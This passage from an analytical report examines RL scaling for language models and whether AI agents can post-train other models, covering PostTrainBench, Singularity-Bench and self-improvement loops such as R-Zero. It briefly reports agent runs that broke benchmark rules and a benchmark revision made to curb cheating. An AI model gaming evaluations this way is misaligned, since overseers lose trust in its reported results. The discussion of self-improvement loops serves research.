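The estimated ceiling depended on the type of curve. A power law, the form researchers usually fit to pretraining, gave an asymptote of 100% when fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and 74% when the fit started at 5,000. The run levelled off near 65%, which favours the sigmoid in this case. If a run stops halfway up the curve, however, its estimated ceiling partly reflects the researcher's assumption that a ceiling exists.

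### Changes that raise the asymptote

A better recipe can bring the model to the same asymptote with less compute, or it can raise the asymptote. Only a higher asymptote helps a loop whose gains have already flattened out.

Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. RL systems usually generate answers with one piece of software and update the weights with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer at higher precision, the asymptote rose from 52% to 61%.

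The update formula also affected the asymptote. DAPO, the GRPO variant behind several of the models discussed earlier, ignores some tokens whose probability has already changed a lot since the model wrote the answer. CISPO, an alternative, limits the weight of such tokens but still uses them in the update, and it had a much higher asymptote. Within DAPO, changing the threshold for ignoring a token also changed the asymptote.

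Other changes mainly affected speed, including changes to how the algorithm averages over answers of different lengths, how it scales the advantages, and whether it penalises long answers. Changing the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 made no clear difference as long as the total number of answers stayed the same.

Khatri and colleagues' summary lists the choice of training problems among the changes that affect only speed, but in their own test, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the asymptote. They also combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then undid them one at a time. Almost every version ended near the same asymptote, including the one without the precision fix and the one without CISPO. Several of the improvements probably prevent the same instabilities, so removing one does little harm while the others remain.

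Once ScaleRL was in place, raising the asymptote mostly took more compute. The fitted values show the cost:

| ScaleRL run | Asymptote | Compute to reach half the gain (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Same model, answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Same model, larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 |

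Longer answers and larger batches each raised the asymptote by 3.5 points, but the model needed more than four times the compute to get halfway there. Larger batches also helped on outside tests, where scores stopped improving with small batches even as the score on the held-back problems kept rising. An agent that watched only the held-back problems would have missed the stall.

Changing the base model had a larger effect. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that activates 17 billion parameters per token, had an asymptote ten points above the 8-billion-parameter model's under standard settings. It passed the smaller model's performance with one-sixth of the RL compute. Scout was also pretrained differently, so size may not explain the whole difference, but a loop confined to post-training could not change either the base model's size or its pretraining.

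The results don't transfer directly to a strict loop. Before RL, Khatri and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on worked reasoning for a total of 32 billion training tokens, so the asymptote describes the base model plus that fine-tuning. The asymptote also measures single-attempt accuracy, so it can't show whether RL expanded coverage.

### How much RL compute buys

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the best-known estimates of how much RL compute improves models at leading companies. In October 2025 he compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. One showed accuracy on AIME rising with RL compute, and the other showed it rising with inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer a question. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord judged that both covered a hundredfold increase.

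Over that range, more inference compute raised the model's accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At the slower rate, going from 20% to 80% takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. A later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and o3 showed a similar rate. Accuracy rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase.

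Ord then tried to express RL gains in terms of pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier estimates, including one from the research institute Epoch AI, suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or three factors of ten. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so Ord calculates that one GPT-sized step would take six, or a million times as much RL compute.

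On this view, RL seemed to deliver gains for little compute only because it started so small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord took a chart from xAI to mean that Grok 4 had already reached parity between RL and pretraining compute in July 2025, and concluded that RL gains for little extra compute were nearly over.

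Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the million-fold figure. If RL needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten as inference, instead of twice as many, it would fall to about 30,000-fold. One critic guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten as pretraining, whereas Ord's figures imply three times as many. The critic's guess would put a GPT-sized step at 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute.

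The same critic also challenged Ord's explanation, which linked the slow gains to how little information RL extracts from each unit of compute. If RL were 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining throughout, every point on its curve would need 10,000 times the compute, but each further tenfold increase would still produce the same gain. The slope becomes shallower only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on.

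Ord accepted this and worked out one way it could happen. R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training, at a roughly steady rate. If the compute used by each training step grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in steps then rises by half that amount with each tenfold increase in compute. This accounts for part of the slowdown, and keeping answers from growing longer than necessary could partly remedy it.

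Critics also argued that companies had increased RL compute much faster than they had collected good training problems. If so, the slope would improve once the supply of problems caught up. A loop of AI agents could help, because writing problems and checkers depends more on research labour than on chips.

### Better reasoning and longer reasoning

RL also teaches models to write much longer reasoning, so every later use takes more compute. To separate the two effects, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He estimated how well the reasoning model did when its answers were as short as the older model's, and then how much it gained from writing more.

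| Test | Gain at equal answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Researchers at Epoch AI had estimated from the same data that each source contributed about half. They measured the RL effect with the model's separate thinking stage turned off, but the model still wrote about twice as much in that mode as the older model did, so their RL share included some of the benefit of longer answers.

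Ord's calculation is also incomplete, because it never tests the older model with long answers. RL is worth 6 points at short lengths on the hardest MATH problems. But if the older model would gain only 5 points there from writing 30 times as much, RL would be worth 29 points of the total 34-point gain at long lengths. Both figures would be correct, because longer reasoning helps mainly after RL has taught the model to use it. A critic made a similar objection by asking whether xAI could match Grok 4 by giving its pretrained model 100 times as much inference compute. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive, but his point was that users must keep paying for it.

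The comparison also starts later in training than those in the earlier sections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already been through post-training, so the table can't show what RL adds to a base model.

The compute an agent uses on each task matters more for a confined loop on fixed hardware than for a company that can buy more chips. If each improved agent writes 30 times as many tokens per task, the same chips can run only one-thirtieth as many tasks, unless other research reduces the compute needed per token. R1-0528's answers were nearly twice as long as its predecessor's, and it made fewer than half as many errors on AIME 2025. Whether longer answers are worth the extra compute depends on how much harder the problems are that the agent can now solve.

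### Newer runs

Experiments from 2026 contradict the idea that every RL run soon levels off, but they leave Ord's estimate of the slope largely untested. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL for 200 steps. The sigmoid fitted their results almost perfectly, but so did a line that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. They then continued training to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute.

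Scores in a run on mathematics alone kept rising and stayed closer to the straight line. Scores in a run on mathematics and programming began to flatten and followed the sigmoid, while the straight line overestimated them by a growing margin. Whether the same base model showed signs of a ceiling therefore depended on the training problems. Predictions for mathematics were more accurate than those for programming and planning.

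In the group's mathematical model, training raises the chance that the system picks a suitable strategy, and the two curves are so hard to tell apart because both approximate that rise over a limited stretch. If the chance moves by 30 percentage points or less, neither curve is off by more than 1%. A good fit to part of a run is therefore poor evidence of where the run will end. The straight line must eventually fail, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

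Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's announcement of its April 2026 model Muse Spark, which reported that training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps. On that trend, each tenfold increase in steps adds the same gain, and compute grows even faster than the number of steps if answers lengthen during training. The result is evidence against an imminent ceiling, but it is consistent with Ord's claim that further gains require much more compute. Testing Ord's slope would require RL and inference curves for one model over several factors of ten in compute, and Cheng and colleagues extended their runs by less than a factor of ten.

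Research on chess, where a program can check every move, supports the view that pretraining limits what RL can add. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's performance after RL is predictable from its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts moves. This implies that, under a given RL recipe, the base model largely determines how well a loop that never changes pretraining can perform. However, chess models learn a single closed game, and agents that kept changing the recipe could change the relationship between pretraining loss and performance after RL.

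### One recipe's asymptote and the loop's ceiling

A fitted asymptote is a limit for one model, one set of training problems and one recipe. Khatri and colleagues state their formula for a fixed model and fixed training data. Agents in a confined loop would keep the base model but could replace everything else. The loop's ceiling is therefore the highest asymptote that any feasible recipe can reach, which can't be measured from a single curve.

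*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* collected the AIME 2024 scores below, all for the widely used base model Qwen2.5-32B-Base. They show how much the recipe can change the limit.

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's RL run | 47.0% |
| SRPO, a later RL recipe | 50.0% |
| VAPO, a later RL recipe | 60.4% |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% |

Better RL recipes added 13 points within a few months, so 47% was not the base model's limit. Distillation scored higher still, but it needed a stronger teacher. These are final scores, not fitted asymptotes, so some of the difference between the RL recipes may come from faster learning rather than a higher limit.

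The shapes of the published curves also suggest that long-run progress depends on changing the training recipe. By the formula for the 100,000-GPU-hour run, the model goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with about five times as much compute. Ord's line for OpenAI shows a similar-looking rise over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The two slopes are not directly comparable because the tests and starting points differ. But OpenAI's line may plausibly join several shorter curves, each of which would have flattened if the company had not introduced new problems, longer answers or better algorithms. If so, human researchers have already been making the kinds of changes that the loop would automate.

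ScaleRL is a reason for caution about how long this can continue. Its parts overlapped so much that removing any one barely changed the asymptote, and the changes that still raised it on the same model required far more compute. People may already have found most of the improvements that take little compute for this kind of task, or they may have tested only variations on one basic method. A study of existing techniques can't show how many undiscovered ones remain.

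Searching for better recipes would take a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues compared single changes in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and used 16,000 for each variant of the full recipe, or more than eight days on their 80 GPUs. Short tests can mislead, because some recipes that lead early end up with lower asymptotes, and some changes may help only at large scale. Fitting a curve to the first half of a run reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

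Smaller improvements take more runs to detect because identical runs give different results. Based on three identical ScaleRL runs, the researchers put the margin of error on the asymptote at two percentage points. The precision fix raised the asymptote by nine points, so one comparison was enough to detect it. To detect a one-point gain reliably, agents would have to repeat each run many times, since halving the error takes about four times as many runs. More capable agents might choose better experiments, but on fixed hardware they would still have to wait for the results.

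## AI agents that post-train other models: PostTrainBench and related tests

In a loop confined to post-training, agents would have to design the training recipes, which people designed in the scaling studies. PostTrainBench (Rank et al., March 2026) is the best-known test of whether they can. Each agent post-trains small base models, and its score depends on how well the resulting models perform.

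### The task and the weighting

The four base models are Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The agent trains a separate model for each of the 28 combinations of a base model and one of seven tests. Each run gives it ten hours on one H100 chip, with no starter code, training data or suggested settings.

AIME 2025 and GSM8K test mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. BFCL tests function calling, in which a model turns a request into a call to a software tool with exactly the right arguments. ArenaHard-Writing covers creative writing, and HealthBench-Easy covers conversations about health. Another language model grades the answers on the last two.

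The table gives averages over the four base models. "Makers' versions" are the post-trained models that the developers themselves released.

| Test | Weight | Base models | Base models shown examples | Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | Makers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.23 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| GPQA | 0.22 | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| HealthBench-Easy | 0.18 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
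| HumanEval | 0.11 | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | 0.09 | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 0.09 | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| BFCL | 0.07 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| Weighted average | | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Each test's weight is proportional to

w = 1 / (makers' score − base score),

and the weights add up to 1. The makers improved AIME by 27.5 points and function calling by 83.5, so a point gained on AIME counts about three times as much. As a result, going all the way from the base score to the makers' score adds the same amount, about 6.2 points, on every test. The overall score is therefore a measure of how much of the distance to the makers' versions the agent covers on an average test. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 36% of it.

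Some runs broke the rules, and Rank and colleagues gave every run that their judging model flagged the score of the untrained base model.

### How the agents worked

Claude Opus 4.5 brought Gemma-3-4B to 37.3% on HumanEval in a run that took 104 steps and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's own model. To keep test problems out of the training data, the agent discarded any exercise containing one of more than 70 function names from the test. After its first training run timed out, it reduced the amount of training data and doubled the number of examples per update. It started its last training run with 48 minutes left.

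The agent's good decisions here were engineering decisions. It used supervised fine-tuning from the start and never reconsidered that method. Rank and colleagues found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and spent its effort on data and settings. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage after fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%.

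PostTrainBench scores can show whether agents are competent at post-training, but they provide little evidence about the upper limit of what RLVR can achieve, because the runs included so little RL.

### How much of the gain is format

A base model can fail a test because the scoring program can't read its answers, as happened with the starting model on ProRL's dice questions. On GPQA, the base models scored 8.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must often have failed to give a readable answer.

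Rank and colleagues measured how much of this a prompt could fix. They showed the base models a few solved examples and left out the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The average score rose from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training, which is two-thirds of the best agent's gain. The standard GSM8K test already included ten worked examples in the prompt, so the rise from 20.4% to 45.0% on that test probably came mostly from dropping the template.

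Function calling accounts for the rest of the agent's lead. If we leave out BFCL and rescale the other weights, Opus 4.6 scores 18.9% and the base models with examples score 19.4%. On the other six tests combined, ten hours of work by the best agent of March 2026 did no better than putting examples in the prompt. About a quarter of the agent's total gain came from GPQA, where its score of 25.5% is about what guessing would produce.

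The agents may still have taught the models more than format. Examples in the prompt barely helped Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, where it scored 0.5%, yet Opus 4.5 trained the same model to 37.3%. An agent could also have taught some real skill while fixing the format less thoroughly than a prompt does. But Rank and colleagues expected that agents could get from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought approaching 50% would probably take distillation, RL or new methods.

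Teaching a model to format its answers is close to sharpening, and a loop can collect that gain only once.

### Why agents beat the makers at function calling

GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI agent, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's own post-trained version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same benchmark, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version, which Hugging Face had specifically trained to use tools. The only other win that Rank and colleagues highlight is much narrower, at 33% against 31% for Gemma on GPQA.

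Function calling is well suited to an agent limited to one chip and ten hours. The calls in PostTrainBench are simple, and the hard part is writing each one in exactly the required form. A few examples in the prompt hardly helped, but fine-tuning on thousands of similar calls can teach a model to use the form automatically. The agent can also check its progress in minutes.

The comparison also favours the agent. Google had to produce one model that could chat, reason, write code and work in many languages, whereas the agent's model had to do well on a single test. Rank and colleagues say the agent's model is likely to be less general, but they did not measure how much performance it lost on other tasks. Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard, describes the averaged score as a measure of broad post-training competence. That description fits the agent, which has to handle 28 different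 jobs. But none of the 28 models it produces needs to be broadly capable, while an improvement loop would need one model that is good at everything research requires.

### Scores since March

Scores on the benchmark rose quickly from the start. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% about half a year later. In June 2026, a post about the benchmark reported 37.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated a forecast that agents would reach the makers' level by September.

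*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) lists official scores from version 1.1, a July revision designed to make cheating harder. The team also ran several agents themselves, on a less powerful chip and with extra written guidance on how to organise the work.

| Agent | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | benchmark's organisers |
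| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% | benchmark's organisers |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0% | benchmark's organisers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% | benchmark's organisers |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4% | Gao and colleagues |
| Makers' versions | 51.1% | benchmark's organisers |

Opus 4.8 had closed 60% of the gap to the makers' versions, and DeepSeek's model had closed 66%. The organisers have also published runs by Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, so this comparison doesn't fully settle the forecast. Still, an agent would have to beat the highest score in the table by nearly 15 points for the forecast to come true.

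Format alone no longer explains the scores. The models that Opus 4.8 trained average almost 16 points more than the base models do when given examples. The lead is 9 to 11 points for the two Qwen models, though about six of those points could come from function calling. It is 22 to 24 points for SmolLM3 and Gemma, which respond poorly to examples. The versions of Qwen3-4B that GPT-5.5 trained averaged 29.6%, below the 31.7% that the untrained model reached with examples.

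The agents also differ in how well they choose experiments, which matters when a loop runs on fixed hardware. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 completed 522 rounds of training over the 28 tasks, and 108 of them improved on its previous best result. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 202 rounds, and 98 of them were improvements. GPT-5.4, which behaved much like GPT-5.5, tended to run many small experiments on a few hundred examples each.

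Part of DeepSeek's lead came from training the small model on the outputs of a larger, stronger one. It did this in 10 of its 28 tasks, mostly for health advice and creative writing, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The rules allow it, but Gao and colleagues note that it lets an agent raise its score with a fairly simple strategy. An agent trying to improve a frontier model would have no larger model to copy.

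### Agents that build RL pipelines

Supervised fine-tuning is easier than RL on long tasks, where an agent has to generate attempts, run them in isolated environments, score them and update the weights, all on the same few chips. *Agent² RL-Bench* (Gao et al., 2026) tests whether agents can design, write, debug and run an RL pipeline in a fixed workspace and on a fixed budget.

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a later test, includes a direct comparison with human work. In one task, agents had 12 hours on four Nvidia GB300 chips to train GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model from Z.ai, as a coding agent. They started from a minimal RL framework and 655 practice tasks, each with a program to check the result. They had no internet access, and the rules prohibited supervised fine-tuning and distillation. This setup is very nearly the strict version of the loop.

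For the human benchmark, Zhou and colleagues adapted the published recipe of Miles, an existing RL framework, to the same chips, tasks and time limit. The score is the average share of tasks solved on two sets: 73 held-out terminal tasks and 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified.

| Pipeline built by | Average share solved |
|---|---|
| People (Miles) | 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.0% |
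| Claude Opus 5 | 51.7% |
| Best agent using an open-weight model | 44.2% |

No agent beat the human pipeline overall, though the top three were statistically indistinguishable from Miles. On the software repairs, which the agents had never seen, Opus 5.5's pipeline produced a slightly better model than Miles did (45% against 42%).

That is a stronger result than anything from PostTrainBench in March, because here the agents had to build complicated systems and could not look up the answer. It suggests that by late 2026 engineering skill was no longer the main obstacle to running a strict loop, at least on this scale. But the agents matched a recipe that people had already published, and methods of that kind were probably in their training data. An accelerating loop would have to find better recipes than the ones people already know, and no agent found one in this task.

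### Post-training a model to do post-training

In the confined loop, each round must make the model a better researcher, and higher scores in mathematics or function calling are only an indirect sign of that. Gao and colleagues trained the relevant skill directly. They turned datasets from research papers and an evaluation platform into 281 small post-training tasks and had frontier models work through them. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models on the records of 324 sessions that were free of common mistakes and ended with an improved model.

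The larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rose from 13.1% to 30.0% on PostTrainBench after fine-tuning. The number of tasks in which it completed at least one training run rose from 15 to all 28, and the number in which it improved on the base model rose from 11 to 26. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% in the same set-up, so fine-tuning on about 1,240 excerpts allowed a fairly small model to match a much larger one on this benchmark.

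The student learned from stronger models, so this is distillation and belongs to the loose version. But it may have done more than copy them, because its scores were close to those of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that Gao and colleagues say is stronger than the models it learned from. Careful selection of the training sessions is a likely reason. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the student scored 53.3% when sessions were filtered for both good practice and a good outcome, compared with 30.7% for good practice alone and 26.1% for outcome alone. A model could in principle filter its own sessions in the same way, but Gao and colleagues did not try this.

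The 281 tasks included difficult mathematics, but the frontier models' sessions on those tasks rarely improved the small model, so the filter removed most of them. This left the student with few examples of how to raise a model's score on hard problems, and on the shorter benchmark it made no progress on AIME 2025. Just as RLVR gets no signal from problems the model doesn't solve, this method got little from research tasks at which the agents rarely succeeded.

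### Anthropic's automated researchers

Research needs new ideas as well as working code. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared agents with people on this. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), made-up claims, leaks of private information and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

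For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a shared survey of the literature. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted the score for the other agents to see. The score was based on three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how much the method had narrowed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, as a percentage of that gap. They then took the geometric mean of these percentages, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

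The best method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a further test the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected for follow-up still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents were not allowed to use a stronger model as a teacher, and 74% of their methods used the small model's own outputs, so these results are better evidence for a loop without a teacher than most PostTrainBench scores are.

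For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

The human researchers, though, wrote one proposal for the study's staff to carry out and never saw a result, while the agents could test about 150 methods and build on whatever worked. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard it as a direct comparison for this reason. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates the agents' performance. If the random error in each score had a standard deviation of two points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about five points better than it was. And the agents had little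 to beat on three of the seven failures, because no human proposal for those scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

In another of their experiments, they started 30 runs from the human proposals and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups ended with similar scores. This suggests that the agents' results came mostly from feedback, and that the quality of the first idea mattered little when an agent could revise it dozens of times. That is encouraging for a loop wherever an experiment takes half an hour and gives a clear score. Where one experiment takes weeks, an agent gets only a few attempts and has to rely much more on its initial judgement.

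### Improving another model and improving oneself

In nearly all these tests, the agent is far more capable than the model it trains. Chen and colleagues report one exception, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general index of AI ability. This early version had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

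An agent can therefore usefully train a model at least as capable as itself. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. It also improved the model's conduct, not its ability, and deceiving less often does not in itself make a model a better researcher. The small number of examples required also suggests that the early version could already behave well and only needed to do so more consistently, which would be another case of sharpening.

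Nobody in these studies then used the improved model to do the next round of research. Gao and colleagues produced a model that is good at post-training, but they used it only to train smaller models, and they say they have not closed the loop.

Training its own successor would be harder for an agent than the existing scores suggest. An agent that trains a small model can use public recipes and datasets to work towards a level that the model's makers have already reached. It would have no such target for its successor, which may have little left to learn from public data. The agent would also need far more compute. DeepSeek's RL run for R1-Zero used 10,000 times as many GPU-hours as an agent gets for one PostTrainBench task.

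Testing whether a round had worked would also take a lot of compute. One full pass through PostTrainBench takes up to 280 GPU-hours, and Opus 4.6's scores varied across repeated passes with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. To measure a one-point difference between an agent and its successor with a standard error of half a point, researchers would have to run each about 26 times, using up to about 14,500 GPU-hours in total. PostTrainBench also covers only the part of research that can be measured with a small model and a fixed test.

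## Loops that make their own tasks and rewards

In PostTrainBench and similar tests, people choose the tasks and supply the scoring. A loop that ran for many rounds would eventually use up any fixed set of problems, because a model learns nothing through RLVR from a problem it always solves. The loop would then need new problems of suitable difficulty and a way to check the answers. Several groups have tried to get both from the model itself.

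### Problems that Python can check

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write small Python programs and then answer questions about them. The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model must then predict the output, find an input that gives a known output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python checks the answer by running the code, and rejects proposed programs that crash or give different outputs when run twice. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

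One of the model's own programs takes a list of numbers and a target, and computes the list's running totals. It looks for a total that exceeds an earlier one by exactly the target, and returns the earlier one. The model was given this program and the output 1, and had to find an input that would produce it. It first tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After three more failed guesses, it tried [2, −1, 1] with the same target. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The third exceeds the second by 1, so the program returns the second, which is 1. The model had written a different input when it proposed the task, but any input that gives the right output counts as correct.

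The model also earns a reward for proposing useful problems. The reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the model solves the problem, but a problem it always or never solves earns nothing. A problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. This favours problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, the kind on which Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that RL added coverage.

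| Starting model | Coding, before | Coding, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5% | 31.6% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2% | 54.9% | 18.8% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6% | 61.6% | 23.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0% | 63.6% | 20.2% | 43.0% |

Larger Qwen models gained more overall. On tests resembling the training tasks, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps while the others kept improving. The self-made problems were about as useful as human ones. Starting from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 46.8% across coding and mathematics. Two models that other groups had trained from the same base on 8,500 and 57,000 human-selected problems averaged 46.3% and 48.6%, respectively.

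All these scores come from one answer per problem, so the gains could be sharpening, where the model more reliably gives correct answers it could already sometimes produce. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve problems, not to propose them, its average score fell by just 1.4 points. Learning to choose its own problems, which would make such a loop self-directing, therefore contributed little.

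### Rounds that make the model worse

Running a Python program shows for certain what it outputs, but most subjects have no such checker. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without one. They made two copies of a base model, a "challenger" that writes mathematics questions and a "solver" that answers each question ten times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. The challenger gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers match that one, and the solver trains on questions where three to seven of the ten match.

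After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base had gained an average of about 6.5 points across seven mathematics tests. Further rounds made models of every tested size worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round.

A majority vote reverses one of the most useful features of RLVR, its strong reinforcement of rare correct answers. Suppose the solver gives the correct answer once in eight attempts and the same wrong answer five times. With a reliable checker, the correct answer would get the largest boost in the group, but a vote counts it as a mistake, and training makes that common wrong answer even more common.

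Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped develop R-Zero, investigated the decline in *Questioning the Questions*. In their tests, Qwen3-4B-Base started at 46.2%, peaked at 49.1% in round three and fell to 34.6% by round ten. The peak gain was less than half that in the original study, mainly because the base model scored higher in this set-up.

They found that many of the challenger's questions had no proper answer because they left out a condition or contradicted themselves. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, rated 76.5% of a sample as valid in round one and 39.5% in round five. Among the questions that passed the filter in round five, only 28% were valid. The filter selects questions on which the solver's answers disagree, which tends to happen when a question has no right answer. Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove ambiguous questions.

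Li and colleagues tested whether this mattered by training the model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions, one with 507 invalid questions and one with those questions repaired. The model's final score was 49.9% with the repaired set and 46.5% with the original.

The challenger also repeated itself. R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing the wording of questions, so the challenger could avoid much of the penalty by rewording the same question. By round five, three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample, and the wording comparison had split the most common type into 22 groups. By round ten, the solver's majority answer was correct for only 2% of the valid questions, so the solver was training almost entirely on its own errors. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a milder decline in a similar loop, where majority votes matched human-verified answers 83% of the time in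 round one and 65% in round five.

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, using labels and reference answers from GPT-5.6 Sol. A frozen copy of the base model then compares pairs of questions to check whether they are the same task. With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base scored above R-Zero's peak in all ten rounds.

R-Quest's improvement still levelled off. Its best score was 51.6% in the first five rounds and 51.9% over all ten, so the last five rounds added 0.3 points. The remedy also uses knowledge from a much stronger model, so it belongs to the loose version of the loop. Only its developers have tested it, and they ran all ten rounds on just one base model.

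### An internal score that stopped tracking progress

A loop can also go wrong when its questions are sound but its measure of progress is flawed. *A-Evolve-Training*, by Shi, He and colleagues, describes a 2026 campaign at Amazon in which agents post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia for a public contest on logic puzzles, such as bit manipulation and algebraic equations.

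In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same training code, which people had written and checked. One agent reran the baseline to measure random variation. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new data mixture, filter or training schedule. The agents edited the code and data, launched the training, repaired failed runs and evaluated the results. A supervising agent then used a report on all eight to decide what to try in the next round. Shi and colleagues say nobody intervened between writing the starting code and the final submission.

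| Round | Internal score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round three, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the model's most obvious weakness. They raised its internal score on these puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely changed. When they gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The supervising agent concluded that the internal score had become misleading. For round four, it asked for changes that might improve the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle. The final model scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the leading entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000 on 1 June 2026.

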